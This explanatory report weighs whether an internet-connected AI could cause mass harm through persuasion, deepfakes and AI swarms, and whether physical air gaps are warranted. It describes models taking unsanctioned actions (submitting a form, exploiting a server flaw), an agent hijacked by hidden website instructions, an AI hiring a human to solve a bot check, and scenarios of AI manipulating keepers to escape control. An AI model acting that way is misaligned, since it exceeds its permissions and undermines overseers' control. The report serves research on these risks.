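# Whether an AI with internet access could cause large-scale harm through information operations, and the case for physical air gaps

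## The two questions and the terms they need

An AI system with internet access can write messages, imitate voices, produce realistic images and run social media accounts, all without controlling a weapon. Researchers disagree about how much damage it could do this way. Some think communication alone could cause mass killing, a war or the collapse of a government, while others think attempts to sway the public are far too weak for that. In a separate dispute, some computer scientists want developers to cut their most advanced systems off from outside networks, as armed forces do with some of their most sensitive computers.

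An answer to one dispute does not settle the other, though people tend to treat the two as one because a disconnected system cannot post anything. If an AI system could talk two countries into a war, disconnecting one company's systems would still leave every other company's online, and a person could copy text from a disconnected machine and post it by hand. If AI-written words and images never did more than nudge opinion, disconnection might still be worthwhile, because an AI system on the internet can also break into computers. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, calls on organisations to start by disconnecting models that are good at hacking. Its argument is based on the risk of break-ins and does not involve persuasion.

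### Influence operations and deepfakes

An influence operation, also called an information operation, is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. Typically, a government agency runs hundreds of fake accounts that pose as residents of a rival country, but a political party, a company or, in principle, an AI system acting alone could also run an operation. Even spreading an accurate news story counts if the accounts involved hide who is behind them.

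The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion changes beliefs through communication, including rational argument, while manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour without the target's full awareness. An influence operation can use both, but not all persuasion is an influence operation. A candidate's signed advertisement, for example, hardly counts as one.

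A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made with AI, of something that did not happen, such as a real general giving an order or an explosion in a street. Deepfakes can be used in influence operations, but they have other uses too. For example, a fraudster might clone a voice to trick an accountant into making a bank transfer, without trying to reach a wider audience.

### What internet access adds

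A language model on its own produces text, which has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. To build an AI agent, developers surround the model with software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a store of notes. Bengio and colleagues call this software scaffolding. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the command and returns the page to the model, which outputs the next command. This loop continues until the task is done or somebody stops it. An AI agent is therefore a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with little human oversight. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers steps with uncertain outcomes, and for such tasks nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

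So internet access belongs to the scaffolding. The same model can be offline in one product and online in another.

Once online, an agent can read news sites, maps and people's public profiles. It can post on forums and social networks, and send private messages to thousands of people at once, each worded for its recipient. It can open accounts under invented names if it can get past the checks websites use to block automated users. With a means of payment, it can buy advertising or hire people to put up posters, film a building or attend a meeting. It can also run code on servers it has rented or broken into.

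Breaking in is hacking, which Bengio and colleagues define as exploiting weaknesses in a system to gain unauthorised access, disrupt its operation or extract information. Running code on a rented server is ordinary computing. Reading, posting and messaging are communication. Opening accounts and paying people are best counted as communication too, because they rely on public services and other people's consent, even when using a false name breaks a website's rules or the law. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by the US developer Anthropic, describes things its Claude models did when they should not have. One model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, which is communication, and another exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, which is hacking.

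Some cases involve both communication and hacking. A phishing email that tricks its reader into giving up a password is communication until somebody uses the password. When someone steals emails by hacking and publishes them before an election, the influence operation depends on the break-in. The claim that communication alone could cause a catastrophe is narrower than the claim that an AI agent on the internet could cause one, so a disaster that depended on a break-in would be evidence only for the broader claim.

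### Three levels of harm

People who argue about influence operations often have very different outcomes in mind, so it helps to fix a scale.

Large-scale harm means mass violence or anything worse. Mass violence means hundreds or thousands of deaths, as when crowds or militias attack an ethnic or religious minority across a region. War between states is worse, as is the breakdown of a government, in which the army, police and courts no longer answer to any common authority. Limited harm is a shifted election or local disorder, such as a riot that the police end within days. It can still be serious, since one election can change a country's course for years, but the state keeps working and few people die.

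Evidence does not carry over easily from one level to the next. A message that moves average opinion by one percentage point could decide a very close election, but that shift is weak evidence about whether the same audience could be brought to kill its neighbours, which takes organisation, weapons and authorities who fail to step in.

In this report, an AI "causes" harm if the harm would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, with only human writers and older tools. Finding AI-made content is not enough to show this, because propagandists started riots and helped to start wars long before there were computers. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that a model adds to what is already present without it.

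### Misuse and unauthorised action

Misuse is harm that a person causes by directing an AI system. A ministry that sets an agent to run ten thousand fake accounts is misusing it, even though the agent is working as the ministry intends. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts as misuse both deploying one's own agent for malicious ends and hijacking someone else's. In one example, Google's Antigravity agent followed instructions that attackers had hidden in a website and stole credentials and code. The agent must have seemed out of control to its user, but the attackers were controlling it.

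An unauthorised action is an act by an AI system that its developer or user neither asked for nor permitted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses the word "unsanctioned" for actions beyond the intended scope of a test. In that case, the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. An action can therefore be unauthorised even when the system is allowed to be online. It also need not involve a plan or a hostile aim, as an agent may simply pursue its assigned task by means that nobody would have approved.

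Disconnecting an AI system can work well against unauthorised action by the system but badly against misuse. A person who wants to use AI to cause harm will look for another route if one is closed, perhaps by using a different model or copying and pasting text by hand. When the system acts without authority, the people around it usually want to stop it, so they will maintain the barrier.

### Four ways to separate a system from the internet

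The air gap is the strictest of these. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sets two conditions for an air gap: the systems on either side have no physical connection, and data crosses between them "only manually, under human control". In Shirey's example, two computers are on opposite sides of a room, and a person moves data between them by carrying a disk across. The US Committee on National Security Systems took the definition in its own glossary from Shirey, and the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards body, draws partly on the committee's.

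That wording leaves out wireless links. In 2022 members of a mailing list on web security discussed adding them, and Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, argued for a stricter test, under which nobody should be able to bridge an air gap without physical tampering that leaves visible evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. A laptop with its wifi turned off in a settings menu would fail, because software can turn the wifi back on, and so could an AI agent that can operate the computer's settings. People also use "air gap" loosely for any machine that is off the internet, which could include servers still wired to the rest of a company's network.

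A sandbox is a closed software environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Web browsers are a familiar example. According to TechTarget's *sandbox (software testing and security)*, if a malicious website exploits a flaw in a sandboxed browser, the damage stays inside the sandbox. Under one definition in NIST's *Sandbox* entry, a sandboxed application is "usually restricted" from the file system or the network, so some sandboxes may have a live connection. Sometimes the connection is there by mistake, as it was in the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

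Filtered access is a network connection that permits only approved destinations or actions. Many schools let pupils open an encyclopedia and the exam board's website, but not social media. An engineer might let an agent download code from a single repository, or read pages without submitting forms. The protection is only as good as the list of what is allowed. Data also still travels in both directions, because a computer has to send a request even to read a page, and that request can carry information out.

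An offline web copy is a store of web pages, such as a downloaded Wikipedia, that a model can search and read without connecting to the live internet. The model's requests go to a disk, so nobody outside receives them. The pages are only as current as the download, and anything that needs a live reply, such as a booking form, does not work. Somebody can carry a copy across an air gap, so a physically isolated model may still have a large part of the web to read.

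### The stages of a model's life

Isolating a model means different things at different stages of its development. These stages overlap because developers alternate between training and testing, and many models never reach the last stage.

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers gather the data beforehand, so the model doesn't need live internet access. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. If the model practises an agent's tasks at this stage, it needs something to browse, and developers have to choose between a live connection and a substitute such as an offline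 copy.

Evaluation is systematic testing, by the developer or an outside body, of what a model can do and what dangers it poses. During evaluation, isolation means keeping the test's simulated networks separate from real ones. An isolation failure matters more at this stage than it might later, because testers of hacking ability normally run the model without the safeguards the public version has.

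The next stage is internal use, when a company's employees may have a model write code or do research well before any customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about models used this way. A true air gap would require employees to work at machines on the model's side of the gap and carry every result across it by hand. Filtered access would disrupt their work less but provide less protection.

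At public release, customers use the model over the internet, through a website or their own software, while the weights stay on the company's servers. This rules out an air gap by definition. The company can still withhold tools such as a browser and let the model only answer questions, but it cannot stop customers from posting the answers.

Some developers publish a model's weights, either from the start or later. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the resulting open-weight model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, warned in a Fortune article (2026) that users can simply strip out the filters that companies build into such models. Each person with a copy can also decide whether to connect it to the internet, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

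## The view that communication alone could bring about a catastrophe

Several prominent AI researchers think that a system limited to words and images could still do enormous damage, because it could get people to act for it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and has since won a Nobel Prize, made this case at a conference in May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said AI models can learn manipulation from human writing, including every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. Hinton argued that models much smarter than people would be very good at it, and that even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He added that someone who can manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington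 without ever going there yourself".

Hinton was clearly alluding to the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though he didn't name the building. Donald Trump urged a crowd of supporters to march there, then returned to the White House while some of them broke in. Hinton's point is that Trump did not have to be present. The comparison is less useful as a guide to what an AI system could do, because Trump was the sitting president, and many in the crowd had followed him for years and had spent two months hearing him say that his opponents had stolen the election. An AI system posting under invented names would start with none of that standing. The harm was also limited, since Congress reconvened that night and certified the election result before dawn.

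In a 2023 essay for the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin pointed out that people use language to create laws, money, religions and nations. They wrote that an AI system that mastered language could therefore trap people in a world of illusions and, if shooting were necessary, could get people to do it by telling them a story.

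In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could help a machine far more intelligent than humans to gain power. The machine might use it to win human helpers, to talk its keepers into releasing it from a closed system, or to persuade governments to adopt a policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought a single helper might be enough. In a 2008 essay he imagined a superintelligent system that finds somebody online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing some laboratory work. Persuasion is only the first step in this scenario, because the laboratory work gives the system powerful technology of its own, after which it no longer depends on people.

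### The argument in steps

Put as a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People control the weapons, money and institutions that a catastrophe would require.
2. People act on what others tell them.
3. An AI system could tell a great many people a great many things, convincingly and at the same time.
4. So an AI system could bring about a catastrophe without having a weapon of its own.

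Few people would dispute the first premise. Armies are buying more drones that can choose their own targets, but commanders still decide when to launch them. An AI that seized control of them would be hacking rather than communicating.

Part of the third premise is also easy to accept, because ordinary software can already send a million messages. A language model can hold a million different conversations, adapting each one to the replies. Experiments are needed to test whether it would be convincing, though Hinton expects that it would. In an interview clip reported by Storyboard18, he argued that people worry about killer robots when the true danger is AI systems' ability to persuade, and that anyone who debated a future system would lose.

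The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It requires that enough people with the means to do terrible harm would do it, or stand aside while others did, because of messages from a source with no authority over them. They would also have to keep believing those messages while relatives, journalists and officials told them otherwise. This is a much stronger claim than the obvious one that people act on messages. Drivers who follow detour signs trust the highway authority, and soldiers who obey orders know who their officers are.

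An AI system could get around this difficulty in several ways. It could address people who are already close to violence and need little persuading. It could forge a message from someone the audience obeys. It could offer money, which works even on people who believe nothing the system says. Or it could spend years wearing down trust in the courts, officials and news outlets that normally restrain people.

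Another answer, from Hinton, is that human persuaders are a poor guide to how persuasive future AI systems will be. If a system is much smarter than its audience, he said in 2023, "You won't realize what's going on". This assumes that persuasive skill keeps rising with intelligence, which it may not. Even a very intelligent persuader can still fail to convince someone who has stopped reading or who trusts a relative more.

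### A human user or the AI itself

People who hold this view disagree about who would do the persuading. Yoshua Bengio described a case of misuse in evidence to Canadian members of parliament, published on openparliament.ca. Training a very large model may cost more than $100 million, but adapting a finished one for a particular task is fairly cheap. He suggested that Russia might take Llama, the model family that Facebook's parent company publishes, and let it talk to people on social media. The operators could use those conversations to make it better at changing political opinions, then release bots that talk to potentially millions of people at once. Bengio was describing a harm to elections. In 2023 he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, as Fortune (2023) reported, though he considered himself the more optimistic of the two.

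Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano sees the danger as a system pursuing its own ends. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a lecture in which he described an AI system that tries to escape human control by recruiting allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other.

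Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton worries someone like Vladimir Putin could give an AI system a malicious goal. Hinton also worries that a system with an innocent goal could turn on people because of subgoals, which are intermediate aims it works out for itself. He thinks gaining control is a likely subgoal because control helps with almost any task.

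The two versions need different evidence. If the danger is a human user, motive is easy to establish because many governments already run influence operations, but it is harder to show that AI adds much to what their staff can do. If the danger is the AI system itself, proponents must also show that it would seek power and hide the attempt, which is a large extra claim. However, they can argue that such a system would be more skilled than any human propagandist has ever been.

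These researchers also fear some harms that don't involve persuasion. Booth (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* that the near-term incident Hinton warned of in November 2026 was a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. An attacker would be more likely to cause such a blackout by breaking into computers than by talking to anybody.

### Incitement of groups already in conflict

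Suppose two communities in a border province have fought over land for decades, and their last clash killed dozens of people. One evening, hundreds of accounts in local messaging groups start posting false reports that men from one community have murdered children from the other.

Before anybody dies, people have to see the reports and believe them over denials from the police and neighbours. Some will, because they have heard similar stories that were true. Fear then has to turn into action, which usually takes organisers, such as a local politician or militia leader who can gather men, hand out weapons and decide where to go. The police and army have to stay away, arrive too late or join in. To kill hundreds or thousands of people, the violence has to spread to other towns and continue after the first night, when people have had time to learn that the children are alive.

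AI could help most at the start of this sequence. A foreign agency with no speakers of the local language could use it to produce fluent messages in that language, along with pictures and voices. An AI system might also write privately to the organisers, but it could not give them followers or order the police back to barracks. In Rwanda in 1994 and Myanmar in 2017, hateful broadcasts or posts came before mass killing, but soldiers and militias did much of the killing.

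This route needs only a weak version of the second premise, because the people it relies on already hate or fear the other side. But this also makes it hard to show that AI caused the deaths. When two groups are that close to a massacre, a rumour spread by a human might have started it, or it might have happened without any rumour.

### A forged event during a military crisis

An AI system lacks authority, but it can forge a message from someone who has it. For example, if two nuclear-armed neighbours had massed troops on their border after a terrorist attack, it could release a fake video of one country's army chief announcing that missiles are on the way.

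The video has to reach somebody who can order an attack, or alarm the public so much that this person feels compelled to order one. It must also remain credible when checked. The army chief's government will deny it within minutes, intelligence officers will compare it with radar and satellite images, and the two leaders may have a hotline. If doubts remain, the leader who has seen the video must decide that waiting is more dangerous than firing. Officers must then carry out the order, and the other side must retaliate rather than accept that the attack was a mistake.

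The forgery would need to fool very few people, perhaps a president and four or five advisers, so experiments that measure how far a message moves average opinion are of little help in predicting whether it would work. It would also have to go undetected until those people acted. A fake exposed after an hour could matter if the government expects missiles to land in ten minutes, but not if it can wait two hours before responding. A forgery that works through public anger acts more slowly, which leaves more time for somebody to expose it.

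Doctored messages have helped start a war before. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, released a telegram he had edited to make it seem that his king had snubbed the French ambassador. France declared war six days later. But Bismarck really did speak for a government, and the two countries were already in a dangerous quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne. Like the rumour in the border province, his telegram influenced people who were already close to fighting.

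### Recruitment and payment

An AI system that can pay people only has to convince them that they will be paid. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in early 2023 had an AI system approach and hire people on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Fortune credits the test to Microsoft, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes such a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded. The job was to solve a puzzle of the kind that websites use to keep out bots. This is an example of an AI system getting a person to do something the system could not do itself, though the researchers had set up the exercise and the task was trivial.

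Organizing a mass killing is much harder than hiring people to put up posters. The system needs funds that banks will not freeze and people who will take instructions from an employer they never meet. If it tells them the purpose, most will refuse and some will call the police. If it hides the purpose by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces, the pieces still have to fit together, and workers who do not know the plan cannot spot mistakes in it. Someone also has to handle something lethal, so the system must find a person with access to a dangerous weapon or facility, or hire an armed group, whose leaders would want to know who was paying.

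Yudkowsky's scenario avoids most of these steps by assuming a system clever enough that it needs to dupe only one person. The scenario depends mainly on the system's scientific ability, because a system that could not design a devastating technology would gain little from finding someone to build it.

Allies who join out of conviction may be more dangerous than paid helpers, because they keep going when the money stops. Christiano's example, in Gibbs's report, is a government that takes drastic action to shut down an AI system. The system spreads confusion, and ordinary people cannot tell whether the trouble comes from AI, from a government abusing AI or from technology companies doing so. Some people might then defend the system, believing they were resisting a coup. Their help could keep it running but would not by itself cause mass deaths. For that to happen, the system would have to use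 the time it gained to do something deadly, or the dispute would have to become an armed conflict between people.

### The slow loss of shared facts and trust

The remaining route could take years and does not depend on a single decisive message. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of it. The paper appeared first as a preprint and later in *Science*, and its 22 authors include Bostrom and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

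A malicious AI swarm, by their definition, is a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, need very little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Platforms could find older networks of fake accounts because their repetition, fixed schedules and rigid scripts made the accounts behave alike. Swarm accounts could use local slang, post at irregular hours and have convincing profile pictures.

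Schroeder and colleagues expect such personas to enter real communities and stay there. The agents could map who talks to whom, identify what each group cares about and adjust their messages to suit. They might also run millions of small trials around the clock, at a pace no human staff could sustain. In each trial, they would post slightly different versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response.

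The aim would be to create a false appearance of consensus. Suppose a woman reads in a gardening group, a parents' group and a football forum that her local election office has been losing ballots. The people who mention it have chatted there for months and seem to disagree about politics, so she sensibly treats them as separate witnesses. If one operator runs all the accounts, she has heard from a single dishonest source. On this view, people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, and the wisdom of crowds depends on members making up their minds independently. People taken in by the posts may also repeat them, adding real voices to the false ones.

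A swarm may still do harm after it is exposed, unlike a forged missile warning. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome being caught, because people who learn that much of what they read online is fake may stop trusting any of it. People could also accuse genuine users of being bots. Harassment by thousands of personas could drive journalists and politicians out of public life before anyone established that the abuse was coordinated.

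In the article's worst case, doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices build up until voters accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting its result. More would have to go wrong for this to end in mass death. Rival leaders might both claim to have won, with no court that enough people trust to settle the matter. Parts of the army would have to take sides or obey orders to fire on crowds. Even then, the country might end up with a compromise or a long dictatorship with few killings. Soldiers and politicians would have many chances to step back over months or years. A swarm could make those outcomes more likely, but it could not bring them about.

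The paper presents these harms as conditional claims, more likely to come true where platforms reward coordinated posting, and predicts that some people will turn to smaller communities and verified news outlets instead. It also acknowledges that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, with one percent of users seeing 70% of the content. It treats the campaign as an example of how cost and pace limit an operation run by people. AI would ease those limits. But if the campaign failed because political opinions are hard to shift, a swarm would face the same difficulty.

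The swarm argument mostly concerns misuse, since it starts with an adversary who operates thousands of personas. It also allows for a case between misuse and a system acting alone, in which groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers built in. An operator could then lose control of a campaign that continued without instructions.

### How disinformation could worsen other crises

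The routes described so far depend on people doing something drastic because of a message. Adam Bales, an Oxford philosopher, describes one that requires much less of them. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) divides the case for an AI-driven one into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, among them disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and wider access to dangerous weapons. The second is that these harms will interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

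The second claim is that if an epidemic alone would do, say, ten units of harm and false health advice alone would do two, both at once would do far more than twelve. Bales explains this mainly by how such problems weaken society's capacity to respond. Inequality can set people against the state, repeated disasters can exhaust institutions, and wealthy people who can shield themselves have little reason to help. Disinformation adds false beliefs and distrust of reliable sources, so people find it harder to agree on what the problem is, let alone what to do about it. There may also be a feedback loop in which disinformation makes a society work less well, unemployment rises, and people who feel shut out become more receptive to disinformation.

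In an epidemic, a false message can lead to deaths in a few steps. If health officials ask people to stay at home but a tenth of the population decides that the disease is a hoax, those people still go to work and to weddings. The infection spreads, hospitals run out of beds, and some people die who would have lived if more people had believed the officials. This can happen without mobs or forged orders, and even when the sceptics are a minority.

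This is probably the most plausible way for small effects on belief to cause many deaths, but it requires an epidemic or some other emergency, so communication would not be acting alone. The catastrophe Bales has in mind, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is far worse than mass violence. In the article, it comes about through extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, or an AI takeover. Disinformation contributes mainly by making it harder for people to organise against these developments. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. He deliberately leaves out ways in which AI might help, such as detecting disinformation, and concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results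 so far.

### Premises that need evidence

Researchers can test parts of the argument, though not all of it, because they cannot stage a catastrophe. The easiest part to test is whether messages from AI change people's minds more than messages from human writers, which experiments can measure directly. A large effect would support the third premise but not the second.

For the second premise, records of real campaigns are more useful than laboratory results, but only if they distinguish people the campaign persuaded from people who already agreed with it. It is similarly hard to tell whether hateful posts or broadcasts caused a past massacre, because the perpetrators may have planned the killing anyway. Researchers can address this by comparing districts where people received these messages with similar districts where they did not.

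There will be less evidence on military crises, because governments keep their deliberations secret and there have been few close calls to study. The key questions are whether leaders and officers have acted on false reports before checking them, and how long the checking took.

The view that the AI system itself is the danger also depends on whether such systems deceive or recruit people without being asked. Developers' records of unauthorised actions are relevant evidence. Hinton's claim about systems much smarter than people is harder to test, because experiments can show whether persuasive skill has risen from one generation of models to the next, but not where it will level off.

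## The view that influence operations are too weak to cause a catastrophe

Many social scientists think that Hinton and others who share his fears underestimate how hard it is to change people's minds. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the Oxford communication researcher Felix Simon, the Zurich psychologist Sacha Altay and the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier called worries about AI-made misinformation "overblown". Simon and Altay returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a run of elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote, and concluded that AI had mattered much less than politicians' own willingness to lie. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view.

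These authors were writing mainly about elections in democracies, and none set out to estimate the chance of a war or a massacre. Applying their work to catastrophes requires the further assumption that if AI content can barely move votes, it is even less likely to make people kill. That is surely right for the average person. But the people who matter in a massacre or a military crisis are not average voters, and this weakens some of the sceptics' arguments more than others.

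### False stories were never scarce

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a greater supply of misinformation matters only if false stories are hard to find or demand for them exceeds supply, and they think neither is true. False stories are free, while good journalism is often paywalled, yet the average internet user reads very few false stories. Most of the reading is done by a small, vocal minority whose members stand out for their low trust in institutions or strong party loyalty. Similarly, people can find conspiracy theories online almost anywhere, but these theories are more popular in more corrupt countries.

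People read much more reliable material than misleading material. The authors therefore roughly estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before it led people to read more additional falsehoods than additional reliable news. Suppose 2% of the news someone reads is false. If AI made false stories 10% more attractive, that person might read 10% more of them, but making the other stories about 0.2% more attractive would add as much reading of reliable news.

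More realistic fakes may not help much either. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that successful misinformation is aimed at people who already agree with its message. These people don't examine it closely, so an old photograph or a video game clip is enough. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024) that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

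This view does not depend on AI being bad at writing or drawing. Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not expect better technology to change the situation, because it does not affect why people want false stories.

However, the argument is much more reassuring about elections than about violence. A campaign to swing an election usually has to win over some people who disagree with it, while a campaign to start a massacre can concentrate on people who already hate the other side and are the most willing to believe it. In the border province imagined earlier, a story about murdered children could matter even if people had heard dozens like it, because it arrived on the night when armed men were waiting for a reason to attack. Daniel Schiff, who tracks political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that in 2024 they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

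Demand for misinformation may also be less fully met in some situations. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis fits best where two evenly matched parties already give partisans all the misinformation they want. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is circulating, which could be the case in a remote district whose language few outsiders speak, or in the first half hour after an explosion.

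### Reaching an audience

A false story has no effect until somebody sees it. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not lower the cost of distributing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated this with a hoax from May 2023, when a Twitter account posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon said that nothing had happened, but it still briefly moved the stock market. They attributed this to the account's blue tick, which made it look like a news organisation, and to several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that shared the picture. If so, an old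 photograph of a bombing might have had the same effect.

Simon and Altay add that people have limited attention. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, and every new message competes with theirs and with entertainment such as football and films.

The claim that AI does not help with distribution fit the tools of 2023, which produced content that people then had to post. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* argues that AI could change how malicious content spreads as well as how much of it there is. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe would distribute content themselves, through agents that join groups, make friends and reply to one another. Kapoor and Narayanan's own essay contains some evidence that AI can affect distribution. They wrote that on platforms such as TikTok, an algorithm picks videos based on their content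 rather than who made them, and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views.

So the broad claim about distribution looks dated, but the point about attention still holds. Even very capable AI cannot increase the time people have. It can take a larger share of that time, but it has to compete with everyone else who wants to be heard while platforms try to remove fake accounts.

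*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that cost and distribution are the main limits. It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack a rival, because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. These fears are a good reason to expect restraint from people who work under their own names, but they would do little to restrain a foreign intelligence agency and would not obviously restrain an AI system acting alone.

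### Why people are hard to fool

These arguments rest on a theory of human psychology that Mercier set out in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans accept far more information than other apes do, and Mercier thinks we can do so safely because we check it.

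Hugo Mercier uses the term "open vigilance" for the checks people apply to what they are told. They ask whether a claim fits what they already know, whether there are good arguments for it, and whether its source is competent and means well. He says people more often err by rejecting something true than by accepting something false. For example, people who refuse a vaccine have nearly always heard the correct advice as well.

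Wiblin objected that these habits evolved in small groups, and that strangers with research budgets now bombard us with claims. He compared this to junk food, which defeats instincts that once kept people healthy. Mercier replied that even with endless cheap calories available, most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. But a small daily error can still do serious harm over twenty years, and Schroeder and colleagues fear roughly this kind of gradual harm from swarms.

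People's vigilance about sources is probably the sceptics' best argument that anonymous accounts have little influence. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a perfect one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly improve the reputation of the person posting it. In experiments, repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, but the effect disappears if they distrust the source. When researchers repeatedly showed Americans false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less.

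An influence operation that lacks a reputation can get around the problem in two ways. It can impersonate a source people already trust, as the Pentagon hoaxer did with a blue tick, although that tends to work only until the real source speaks up. It can also build a reputation of its own. If a persona has spent a year giving good advice in a gardening group, the members no longer see it as a stranger, so being wary of strangers won't protect them from it.

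Mercier's theory also holds that people change their minds when they hear good arguments, so a much more capable AI that could produce better arguments than anyone else should change more minds. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier called the persuasive power of personalised AI content unproven. Simon and Altay now accept that conversations with language models can change opinions on many subjects, but they suggest that the models persuade mainly because the facts support their arguments. In one experiment, a model reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme.

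That suggestion is now much harder to defend. Six months later, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reported that models can also talk people into such theories. Thomas Costello also led the earlier experiment.

### A prediction about better AI

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction covers future models as well as those of 2025, so later models could prove it wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say their views apply to everything that people call AI, not just language models.

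Their critics think this has already failed. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 414* that "Superpersuasion is here" after an experiment in which one of Anthropic's Claude models beat humans at steering people towards right or wrong answers. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study in which GPT-4 usually beat human opponents in debates when it had some information about the person it was addressing.

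Neither experiment quite tests the prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, in ways that lose them money, break the law or get them hurt. Changing your mind in a debate or giving a wrong answer in a quiz has little or no consequence. The reply's more relevant evidence is the suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and the case of a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a companion on an app called Replika. But the reply's claim is only that the chatbot "potentially" persuaded him. Such cases suggest that AI can influence someone in a dangerous state of mind, but they don't show that it does so better than a skilled human manipulator would. The evidence does not refute the prediction, but it weakens the broader claim that AI is not very persuasive.

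### Personal targeting and chatbot companions

Simon and Altay doubt the common expectation that language models will make propaganda far more effective by writing a different message for every voter. In the studies they review, tailored messages from GPT-4 did no better overall than general ones, and the benefit of targeting shrank once it used more than a few facts about a person. The sender still has to obtain accurate personal data and pay to reach each recipient. People also dislike messages that seem to draw on too much information about them, and campaign staff often ignore their data and go with their instincts.

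Some of these obstacles have already shrunk. In 2023 the three authors wrote that language models had no direct information about their users. By 2025 Simon and Altay were describing memory features in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as well as experiments in which models inferred people's locations and jobs from their online writing. The habits of campaign staff would not constrain an automated operation. People's dislike of intrusive messages should last longer, although a persona that has chatted with someone for months can use information from those conversations without revealing it.

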